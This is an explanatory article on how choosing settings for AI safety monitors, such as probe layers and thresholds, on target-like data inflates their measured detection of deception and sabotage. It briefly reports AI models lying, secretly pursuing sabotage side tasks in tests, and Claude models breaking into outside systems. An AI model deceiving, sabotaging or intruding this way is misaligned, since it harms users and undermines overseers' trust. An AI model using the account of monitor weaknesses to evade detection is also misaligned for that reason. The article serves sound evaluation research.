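# How tuning on test-like data inflates the measured performance of AI safety monitors

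## What a safety monitor is and how it is scored

A safety monitor is a tool that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states for a harmful or dishonest behaviour, such as lying to a user, sabotaging software or helping someone break into a network. When the score passes a chosen level, the monitor raises an alarm, and the developer can then block the reply, run a check that uses more compute or ask a person to look. A monitor's settings are the choices that the training procedure leaves to the builder, such as which part of the model to read, how to word the instructions and where to put the alarm level. Builders often try several options on labelled examples and keep the one that scores best. If those examples come from the same behaviour that the builders use to report the monitor's performance, the reported figure can be higher than the monitor would reach on a behaviour for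 which nobody had labels.

Developers act on such figures. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that developers rely on safety evaluations to decide, among other things, whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to ship with it. It adds that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. The guide concerns tests of how a model itself behaves, but a monitor is one of the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes evaluations of the company's automated monitoring in its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. An inflated score could persuade a developer to release a model while relying on a safeguard that misses half of what it should catch. Doubt about the score also makes it harder to act on a monitor's warnings. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector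 for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that people need evidence that a detector works before they pause a deployment because it fired.

### Two kinds of monitor

One kind of monitor is a language model instructed to judge a transcript. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, add each user request to a fixed detection prompt and have a Gemini model answer yes or no. Other monitors give a score. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had GPT-5.5 Pro read another model's transcript, including its written reasoning, and rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the other model had lied. They counted 8 or above as a lie. A model can also monitor itself. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and Claude assesses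 the conversation so far.

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal numbers, called activations, as input instead of its text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of these numbers. It revises that list at each of its layers, of which a large model has dozens. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe needs almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Kramár and colleagues combined the two kinds of monitor. They used a probe for the clear cases and sent under 10% of requests on to a language model, and the pair missed fewer attacks than the language model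 did alone.

### One probe from start to finish

A probe that Cooney and colleagues tested shows the whole procedure. They take statements from a collection of true and false facts, put each one after an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and cut off the statement's last five words. Then they run the text through the model and save the activations. The instruction supplies the label, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

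Next, they keep the activations from a single layer, at the last five tokens of each shortened statement. No theory determines which layer to use, so they try different layers with three types of classifier and several technical options, and compare the results on examples reserved for tuning. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on one part of the data and scoring on the rest. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six training datasets. For each dataset, the researchers picked the probe that scored best on a labelled evaluation set.

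The next step is to fit a linear classifier, which has one weight for each number in the list of activations, plus a constant *b*. With weights *w* and activations *x* at one token, the total for that token is the weighted sum *w·x*. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, adjusts the weights until deceptive examples tend to get high totals and honest ones low totals.

A real reply has many tokens, though, and the monitor needs one number. The common solution is the mean over the reply's *n* tokens:

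score = (*w·x*₁ + *w·x*₂ + … + *w·x*ₙ) / *n*

Cooney and colleagues average in this way over the model's whole message except its reasoning. A builder could also take the highest token score, the last one, or some weighted average, and the choice can determine whether the monitor works. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe with plain averaging missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, probably because a few harmful tokens have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands. A linear probe that took the peak of a moving average missed under 2% of them, but it raised false alarms on about 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging.

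The last setting is the threshold. The probe adds *b* to the score, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe raises an alarm on 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. This requires no examples of deception, only text that one can safely assume is honest.

### Turning scores into a grade

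Suppose a monitor has scored ten replies, four of them harmful.

| Reply | Truth | Score | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.90 | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.80 | yes |
| D | harmful | 0.70 | yes |
| E | harmless | 0.60 | yes |
| F | harmless | 0.40 | no |
| G | harmful | 0.35 | no |
| H | harmless | 0.30 | no |
| I | harmless | 0.20 | no |
| J | harmless | 0.10 | no |

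The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful examples that the monitor flags. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags A, B and D but misses G, so the TPR is 3/4, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that it flags. It flags two of the six, C and E, so the FPR is 2/6, or 33%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of harmless examples that the monitor does not flag. Here it is (75% + 67%) / 2, or 71%. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because harmful cases are usually rare. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

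All three figures depend on the threshold. If the builder raises it from 0.5 to 0.65, reply E no longer triggers an alarm and balanced accuracy rises to 79%, although the monitor's scores are unchanged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each score above all six harmless replies, D above five and G above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A monitor that guesses at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

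An operator, however, must choose one threshold, usually a strict one. At an FPR of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day produces 10,000 false alarms. Researchers therefore also report the TPR at a fixed FPR. They decide what rate of false alarms is tolerable, set the threshold to match, and measure the share of harmful examples the monitor still catches. If the toy monitor may raise no false alarms, the threshold must be above C's score of 0.80, so the monitor catches only A and B, for a TPR of 50%. Six harmless examples are too few to measure the TPR at an FPR of 1%, because a single false alarm among them already makes the FPR 17%.

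A monitor can have a high AUROC but a low TPR at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues chose a probe design with a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% FPR, and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Monitors with similar AUROCs may also differ considerably in use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent secretly works on a side task. The strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that worked from the agent's visible actions. At a 1% FPR, the gap could be much wider. With one of the agents, a probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than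 the language-model monitor did.

Sometimes a monitor's scores are informative but its threshold is wrong. When Cooney and colleagues tested the probe described above on models they had trained to lie, its median AUROC was 0.75 and its median balanced accuracy was 0.52. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary replies barely separated them.

These measures are only as reliable as the labels used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% FPR, but a stronger classifier labeled which conversations were potentially harmful. The 78% therefore measures agreement with that classifier, including any mistakes it makes.

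### Which data may choose the settings

In standard machine learning practice, researchers fit a model's weights on a training set, choose its settings on a validation set, and report its score on a test set that should play no part in the first two steps. The three sets are often drawn at random from one pool. The test score then estimates how well the monitor will do on more of the same material, not on different material.

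Kramár and colleagues instead deliberately made their validation and test sets different in kind, and no prompt appears in more than one of their sets. For ordinary harmless traffic, the validation set contains only non-coding requests and the test set contains only coding requests. Long prompts and jailbreaks (rewordings that disguise a harmful request) appear only in the test set. They did this so that nobody would tune a threshold to the kind of data later used to test it.

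The rest of the subject depends on how much the builder knows about the behaviour of interest when choosing settings. The source data are the labelled examples the builder has before encountering that behaviour, and the target data are examples of the behaviour itself. There are three levels of access.

With *test-set access*, the builder chooses a setting by its score on the same examples that give the reported result. Hollinsworth and colleagues do a mild version of this when they compare monitors at a 1% FPR, because they set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test set. They do this for every monitor, so it distorts the comparison between monitors less than it distorts the absolute figures.

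With *target-sample access*, the builder does not use the test examples but has other labelled examples of the same kind. Four of the six evaluation datasets in the study by McKenzie and colleagues have a development portion of this sort, with between 274 and 1,028 examples each. McKenzie and colleagues used these portions to pick their preferred probe design and found that adding as few as 32 of the examples to the training data improved a probe.

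With *source-only access*, the builder has no labelled target data and must fix every setting beforehand. A choice made with test-set or target-sample access is an oracle selection, because it uses knowledge that a source-only builder lacks. Both kinds of access let the builder use knowledge of the target, but test-set access also lets the builder pick a setting that scores well on the test set by luck.

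Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on examples of models instructed to lie. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on fresh examples of such lies, but 0.52 on models trained to lie, for which they had done no such tuning. The drop should not be attributed entirely to tuning, because the trained models told a different sort of lie, and the probe also did badly when the researchers merely instructed a model to hide one of the same secrets.

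### Why real examples are scarce

Whether source-only access is the right standard depends on what the monitor detects. Experts can write and label requests for help with a cyberattack, and real users supply more, so a builder who tunes a misuse monitor on such requests is using information that the deployed monitor would have. By contrast, Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome.

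Deception is hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead her. A model may also be playing a role. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt casting it as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a breach, it denied the breach in the style of a novel, complete with descriptions of the agent's posture. In other cases, a prompt may change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen was arguably not a lie. Labels based on a model's written reasoning help for now, but they would mark a deceptive response as honest if the reasoning did not reveal the deception.

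Researchers fill the gap with staged examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who note that models rarely deceive spontaneously, assembled 163,016 transcripts. About three-quarters of these are existing dataset items with an added follow-up question, such as whether the answer was accurate. They avoid much of the labelling problem by targeting statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Their sabotage tests are also staged, since the agent is instructed to pursue the hidden task. Staging provides plenty of source data, and the probes they trained on the transcripts did well on the sabotage tests, but it does not provide examples of a model scheming on its own initiative.

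Real incidents are too rare to be of much use for tuning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like those in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. Because it covered only one kind of event, it does not show how often models deceive. A builder tuning a monitor for that kind of event would have only four positive examples, all from tests that the same outside partner built, and missing one would lower the TPR by 25 percentage points.

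## Why choosing the best setting inflates the score

Suppose a builder trains a probe at each of a model's 32 layers, scores all 32 probes on the same labelled examples of lying, and reports the highest AUROC. Each score depends partly on luck, because the examples are only a sample, and the highest score probably benefited from more luck than most. The winning layer may also suit this particular kind of lie, which the builder could only learn from labelled examples of it. Both effects push the reported score above what a builder with only source data would achieve, but they need different remedies.

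### Splitting the gap in two

Let A(*s*) be the true target score of a setting *s*, meaning the AUROC the monitor would reach with that setting on an unlimited supply of target data. Let Â(*s*) be the score that the builder measures on a finite target sample. The builder picks the setting with the highest measured score, which we can call *t*. Source data would have pointed to some setting *r*, perhaps a different one. The builder reports Â(*t*), but someone without target labels would deploy *r* and get A(*r*). Adding and subtracting A(*t*) splits the difference:

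Â(*t*) − A(*r*) = [Â(*t*) − A(*t*)] + [A(*t*) − A(*r*)]

The first bracket is the *selection optimism*, the reported score of the chosen setting minus its true score. The second is the *target-information advantage*, the true score of the chosen setting minus the true score of the setting that tuning on source data would have produced.

Suppose a builder with only source data would choose layer 12, which has a true AUROC of 0.70 on the target. Layer 20 scores highest on the target sample, at 0.84, but its true AUROC is 0.78. Reporting 0.84 overstates what the builder would get by 0.14. Of that, 0.06 is selection optimism (0.84 − 0.78) and 0.08 is target-information advantage (0.78 − 0.70).

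Now the builder scores layer 20 on new target examples. These played no part in the choice, so the expected score is 0.78. This removes the selection optimism, but the score is still 0.08 higher than a source-only builder could expect. A clean test set is therefore not enough if the examples used for tuning show the same behaviour as the test. A larger tuning sample brings Â(*t*) and A(*t*) closer together, but it also helps the builder find the layer that is best for the target, so the target-information advantage tends to grow.

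*Selection optimism* cannot be negative on average. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best setting, whose measured score equals its true score on average. The average winning score is therefore at least the best true score, and the winner's true score cannot be higher than that. But the target-information advantage can be negative. If the target sample is small and noisy, the builder may choose a setting that performs worse on the target than the one source data would have suggested, and still report an inflated score for it.

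Both bracketed terms are zero on average if the builder chooses the setting using source data and then tests once. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the researchers compared all 32 layers of a model by cross-validated AUROC on the training data and kept the earliest layer with the highest value. They then tested probes at that layer on evaluation sets from other distributions, so those sets did not influence the choice of layer.

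Selection optimism is an old problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists three other names for it, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and post-decision surprise, and classes it as a case of regression to the mean. The target-information advantage is less familiar, perhaps because in most of machine learning the tuning data and the deployment data are supposed to be alike. This advantage is also legitimate for misuse monitors, because their builders have real requests to tune on.

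### The best of 32 useless probes

Probes that detect nothing show how large selection optimism can be. Every setting has a true AUROC of 0.5, so the target-information advantage is zero and any measured AUROC above 0.5 is luck.

The AUROC depends only on how the monitor ranks the examples. If the scores carry no information, every ordering of the examples is equally likely, and a standard result about ranks gives the standard error (the typical size of the luck in one measurement) for *m* positives and *n* negatives:

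SE = √[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)]

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard deviation of a useless probe's score is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041, so a single useless probe will score between 0.46 and 0.54 about two times in three.

The builder reports the best of *k* such scores, however. If the scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected maximum, counted in standard errors above the mean, is

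*k* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*k*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one score falls below *x*. The integral takes each possible value of one score, weights it by the chance that the other *k* − 1 scores are all lower, and multiplies by *k* because any of them could be the highest. It has no simple general solution, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it numerically, and *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives values for the expected distance between the highest and lowest score, which is twice the expected maximum. For *k* = 32, the tabulated value of the integral is 2.07, so the best of 32 useless probes has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041, or about 0.585.

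That would look like a weak but real signal. An ordinary two-sided significance test on the winning probe that ignored the other 31 would give a p-value of about 0.04.

A smaller test set increases the inflation. With 38 positives and 75 negatives, the standard error is 0.058, and the best of 32 settings reaches 0.619.

| Independent settings tried | Expected best, in standard errors | AUROC with 100 positives, 100 negatives | AUROC with 38 positives, 75 negatives |
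|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.523 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.563 | 0.589 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.585 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.603 | 0.645 |

There is also a general upper bound, which is easier to remember:

selection optimism ≤ SE × √(2 ln *k*)

To prove the bound, let *M* be the largest of the *k* errors and let λ be any positive number. Then e^(λ*M*) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all *k* errors, and for bell-shaped errors the average of that sum is *k* e^(λ²SE²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to λ times the average of *M* is at most the average of e^(λ*M*), and so is also at most *k* e^(λ²SE²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the average of *M* is at most (ln *k*)/λ + λSE²/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln *k*)/SE, which gives the bound.

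The proof doesn't require the settings to be independent or equally good. The chosen setting can't be luckier than the luckiest one, so the bound also covers useful monitors, provided SE is the largest standard error among the settings. But the bound is loose for small *k*, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it hopelessly inaccurate in small samples. For 32 settings, the bound is 0.608 with 100 examples of each class and 0.652 with the smaller test set, compared with the 0.585 and 0.619 calculated above.

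### Settings that make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in this calculation. Each layer revises the previous layer's activations, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same examples right and wrong.

Suppose the errors of any two settings have a correlation of 0.9. Then 90% of the variance in each error comes from a component shared by all the settings, and 10% comes from a component specific to that setting. The shared component moves every score up or down together, so it doesn't affect which setting scores highest, and it averages out to zero. Choosing the best setting therefore inflates the score only through the specific component, whose standard deviation is √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.32, times the full standard error. This shrinks the excess over 0.5 to about a third of its previous size. The best of 32 useless probes now reaches 0.527 with 100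 examples of each class, and 0.538 with 38 positives and 75 negatives.

A real layer sweep would probably give a score between 0.527 and 0.585, because distant layers have less in common than neighbouring ones. Measured effects vary widely. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case.

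Real tuning procedures can make the measured error far too low even when the builder adjusts only one or two settings. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on simulated gene data that contained no information about the classes. Each dataset had 20 samples from each of two classes, with 6,000 random numbers per sample. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and kept the setting with the lowest estimated error. The true error, measured on 20,000 further samples, was 50%. The cross-validated error of the winning setting averaged 37.8% for the classifier with one setting to tune and 41.7% for the classifier with two. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

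Varma and Simon also give an argument that doesn't assume a bell curve. Suppose *K* settings all have the same true error, and their estimated errors are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it. The lowest estimate falls below the true error unless all *K* estimates fall above it, so this happens with probability 1 − (1/2)^*K*. With five settings, the probability is about 97%.

Varma and Simon proposed repeating the tuning inside every round of cross-validation, a procedure now known as nested cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* notes that the statistician Stone had already defined this procedure, and that Varma and Simon's paper is important because it showed how large the bias could be in practice.

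### Few positives, many settings, small differences

Rare behaviours are a problem because harmless text, though easy to collect, cannot make up for a shortage of harmful examples. With 38 positives, adding negatives lowers the standard error from 0.058, but never below 1/√(12 × 38), or 0.047. The best of 32 independent useless probes would still average about 0.597. With only four positives, as in Anthropic's search for real incidents, the best of 32 would average nearly 0.8, however many harmless transcripts the builder added.

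The true positive rate (TPR) is even noisier, because it depends only on the positives. If 32 independent monitors with fixed thresholds each catch half of all harmful examples, the standard error of each monitor's measured TPR on 38 positives is 8 percentage points, and the best of the 32 will appear to catch about 67%.

Beyond the first few settings, the number of settings matters less than the number of positives. The bound grows with the square root of a logarithm, so going from 32 settings to 1,024 raises it by only 41%. Doubling the number of examples of each class would cut the standard error by the same factor. But the number of settings grows quickly when a builder combines several choices. Thirty-two layers, four ways of averaging over tokens and eight strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make 1,024 combinations, even if many of them behave almost identically.

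Choosing the best setting can inflate a score greatly when an analyst makes thousands of small choices. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this with brain scans. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to the experiment before analysing them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all of their data before splitting the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier was apparently over 90% accurate at telling which of two tasks a person was doing, where chance is 50%. They then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results.

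The original analysis had selected voxels that showed the same accidental pattern in both the training and test halves, so the two halves were not independent. When the researchers selected voxels using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object the person was looking at fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis had therefore produced one real finding and one spurious one, and readers could not have told which was which from the two scores.

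Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this circular analysis, or double dipping. They reviewed all 134 relevant brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not conclude that those 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not rest on the circular part and the distortion may be slight. A 2010 follow-up by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, collected answers from five researchers with different views of the problem. Several thought slight distortions were common and severe ones uncommon, but they were guessing, because the size of a distortion is unknown until somebody reanalyses the data.

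One of the five, the statistician Thomas Nichols, noted that the bias falls to zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. Similarly, the larger the true difference between two settings, the less often chance decides which one scores higher, and the less the winning score is inflated. Suppose two settings have independent errors, with a standard error of 0.041 each. If they are equally good, picking the higher score inflates the AUROC by 0.023 on average. If one is truly better by 0.05, this selection optimism is 0.016, and if it is better by 0.10, only 0.005. At a true difference of 0.15, the better setting nearly always scores higher, and the selection optimism is below 0.001.

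Several layers often seem to score almost equally well. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the choice of layer on 50 random splits of the same 444 programming tasks. The layer chosen most often won only 16 times and its neighbour won 13 times. The scores of the layers around the peak were statistically indistinguishable, so luck could easily decide which one was chosen. But neighbouring layers probably share most of their errors, so choosing the best one raises the score less than it would with unrelated options. Luck may be a more serious problem for claims about which layer holds the information than for the score.

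### When a worse method wins

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that selection optimism raises some methods' scores more than others, so it can distort comparisons between methods.

One experiment measured the effect on 13 standard datasets, using a classifier with two settings. In the flawed procedure, the researcher tunes both settings on all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study, then splits the data into training and test portions and measures the error. In the sound procedure, the researcher tunes the settings separately within each split. The flawed procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The largest difference was on a breast cancer dataset, where the flawed procedure gave an error of 26.3% and the sound one gave 27.5%.

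These numbers are much smaller than the 12 points that Varma and Simon found, probably because the datasets were larger and contained real patterns, so a setting could score well because it was actually better. But on many of the datasets, they were about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms, which researchers publish papers about.

More settings can also make a classifier perform worse on new data. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that has a separate scaling factor for every input. On a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version did better on the criterion used for tuning (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its error on test data was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so a perfect search could not have done worse. The search had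 fitted chance patterns in a sample of 170 people. A monitor builder who tunes many settings on a handful of target examples could likewise end up with a negative target-information advantage and a very good reported score.

Cawley and Talbot also examined a shortcut used in many published studies. Researchers tuned the settings on the first five of a dataset's 100 training sets and used the median of the five results for all 100. The shortcut reuses some test examples, because an example in one of the five training sets may appear in the test set of another split. To check whether this reuse was the only problem, Cawley and Talbot generated artificial data in which no example appeared twice. The shortcut still gave a lower error than the sound procedure. The median of five choices is steadier than a single choice, so the shortcut measures the error of a classifier tuned on five training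 sets, when in practice its builder would have only one.

This is closely related to the target-information advantage. The test examples are untouched and the measured error is accurate for the settings used, but the settings were chosen using information the builder would not have. One difference is that the extra data here came from the same distribution, while oracle selection for a monitor uses information about a behaviour the builder has not yet seen. I expect the unseen behaviour to matter more, because its best settings may be quite different from those for the source data, but the experiment cannot show whether this is true.

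The shortcut also distorted comparisons. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers under the sound procedure. When they used the shortcut for only one of the three, that classifier scored significantly better than the other two. Using the shortcut for all of them was still unfair, because it helped some more than others. On the heart disease data, it lowered one classifier's measured error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. In a further test, it did the most to hide the weaknesses of the least reliable tuning methods.

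A difference in the number of settings has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher compares a probe at the best of 32 layers with a language-model monitor using the best of three prompts. If all the errors are independent with a standard error of 0.041, the search adds 0.085 to the probe's AUROC and 0.035 to the language-model monitor's. A language-model monitor that is truly better by 0.03 would then come out 0.02 behind on average. Which monitor gains more also depends on how correlated the errors are. If the layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the prompts' errors are independent, the probe gains only 0.027 from its 32 layers, less than the 0.035 the language-model monitor gains from three prompts.

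*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated contests between two equally good systems, each reporting its best score on the examples used for its search. When both systems tried three candidates, the first won 48% of the time, which is about chance. When the first tried 50 candidates and the second still tried three, the first won 94% of the time. The first system's reported score was 4.0 points too high on average and the second's was 1.5 points too high, so a 2.5-point gap was enough to produce that win rate. Both systems used the same examples in these contests; when each had its own random draw, the one with more candidates won between 71% and 88% of the time.

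They also tuned prompts for 11 real language models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The winning prompts scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Not all of that gap is luck, because the reference is a nearly equal-weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts' scores, and a winner that really was better than the rest of its shortlist would also score above it.

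## Choosing the layer and the token position

Someone building a probe for an 80-layer model can choose from 80 sets of activations, and trying them all takes little compute. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report that scoring a probe at every layer with 5,000 examples takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Researchers often plot the scores by layer, and it is tempting to report the highest one.

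The builder must also choose which tokens to read. The options include the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the reply, the marker that ends the reply, and the model's yes-or-no answer when asked afterwards whether it lied. Eighty layers and four positions make 320 candidate probes, and the different ways to combine the scores of several tokens add more.

### Why the best layer varies

The best layer to probe can depend on which token the probe reads and on the size of the model. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 language models to recover facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. When they read the word's own tokens, about 70% of the signal was already in the token embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer changes it. When they read the end of a prompt that asked for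 the last letter, the signal peaked at about a tenth of the model's depth and rose again past the halfway point. This second rise was much larger in large models than in small ones.

The best token position also varied by task. For identifying a word's last letter, a probe on the word's final token was 31 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that used only simple features of the word, while a probe on the average of all its tokens was 18 points more accurate. For the first letter, the averaged probe beat the baseline by 51 points and the final-token probe by 43. Acharya and colleagues chose the layer with held-out data, but for each task they kept whichever of the two probes scored higher. They report that their conclusions also hold for the other probe.

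Safety probes show the same variation. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that the layer whose activations most clearly revealed that a model recognised a test changed with model size in both the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compared probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 that were prompted to lie. From the smallest model to the largest, the best layers were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62. However, each of these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so other layers may have scored almost as well, and the jump to layer 33 may mean little.

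The kind of deception can also matter. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples and tested them in more realistic settings. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, a personal replication on a smaller model, notes that the original study compared layers before choosing layer 22 of 80. It also reports that the original results were sensitive to the layer on one test, in which a model conceals insider trading.

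### The selection penalty

Suppose a builder has a validation set and a test set. The validation set picks the layer, and the selection penalty is the amount by which the test set could have done better by picking for itself:

selection penalty = highest test score over all layers − test score of the layer chosen on validation data

If layers 10, 20 and 30 score 0.80, 0.83 and 0.81 on validation data and 0.79, 0.80 and 0.86 on test data, choosing by validation score selects layer 20, which has a test score of 0.80. The highest test score is 0.86, so the penalty for choosing on validation data is 0.06. We can't tell from these scores whether layer 30 is really better or only did better on the test set by chance.

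The penalty cannot be negative, because the highest test score is at least as high as any other. On average, it equals the whole gap Â(*t*) − A(*r*) from the previous section, where *t* is the layer with the highest test score and *r* is the layer that the validation set picks. This is because the test data had no influence on the choice of *r*, so the test score of *r* is correct on average. If both sets contain the same behaviour, the penalty is mostly luck, plus any loss because a small validation set may miss the best layer. If the validation set contains a different behaviour, the penalty also includes the target-information advantage.

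*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* measured the inflation directly. The researchers tested six models for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from sensors on the scalp. They ran a trained version and a randomly weighted version of each model on three datasets. For each of the 36 combinations, they fitted a linear probe at every stage of the model, chose the stage on validation data, and scored that choice once on the test data. They also recorded the highest test score from any stage, but only to see how much choosing the stage on test data would have raised the result.

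The penalty averaged 0.034 but was very unevenly distributed across the 36 combinations. It was zero in 10 of them, and the median was about 0.017. The six largest penalties, all from one dataset, made up nearly two-thirds of the total.

| What the probe had to tell | Test recordings | Mean penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 159 | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Which of four movements a person imagined | 1,152 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
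| Which of two movements a person imagined | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The scores are AUROCs except in the task with four movements, where they are accuracies. The penalty falls as the test set grows, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The 159 recordings in the Alzheimer's test are five-second pieces from four people. A layer that happens to suit one of those people gets dozens of recordings right at once, so luck can affect the score much more than it would with 159 independent examples. In the task with four movements, the trained models' best layers were only 28% to 34% accurate, and guessing gives 25%, so the layers had little room to differ.

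Choosing the layer by test score would also have changed the researchers' conclusions. Many layer studies test whether a middle layer holds more information than the model's final output. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest test score can never find that it scores below the output, because the output is one of the candidates. In 9 of the 36 combinations, the layer chosen on the test set beat the output, but the layer chosen on the validation set scored more than 0.01 below it. In the most striking case, a middle layer scored 0.006 above the output when chosen on the test set, but 0.139 below it when chosen on the validation set. A middle layer kept a real lead in 11 combinations. The largest lead was 0.202, but the same model with random weights had a similar peak, so that lead came from the model's design and not its training.

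The deficit of 0.139 combines good luck on the test set with bad luck on the validation set, so it also does not prove that the middle layers were that much worse. The validation set for the Alzheimer's task had only 157 recordings, and the choice of layer was unstable. For one model, several layers had nearly equal validation scores and two runs picked different ones, so the advantage of training over random weights was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

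### Smaller effects in language models

Lee and colleagues found much less inflation in probes that detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. They first chose layers by ordinary cross-validation, then repeated the whole procedure with nested cross-validation, which uses separate examples for choosing the layer and scoring the probe. No estimate changed by more than 0.010.

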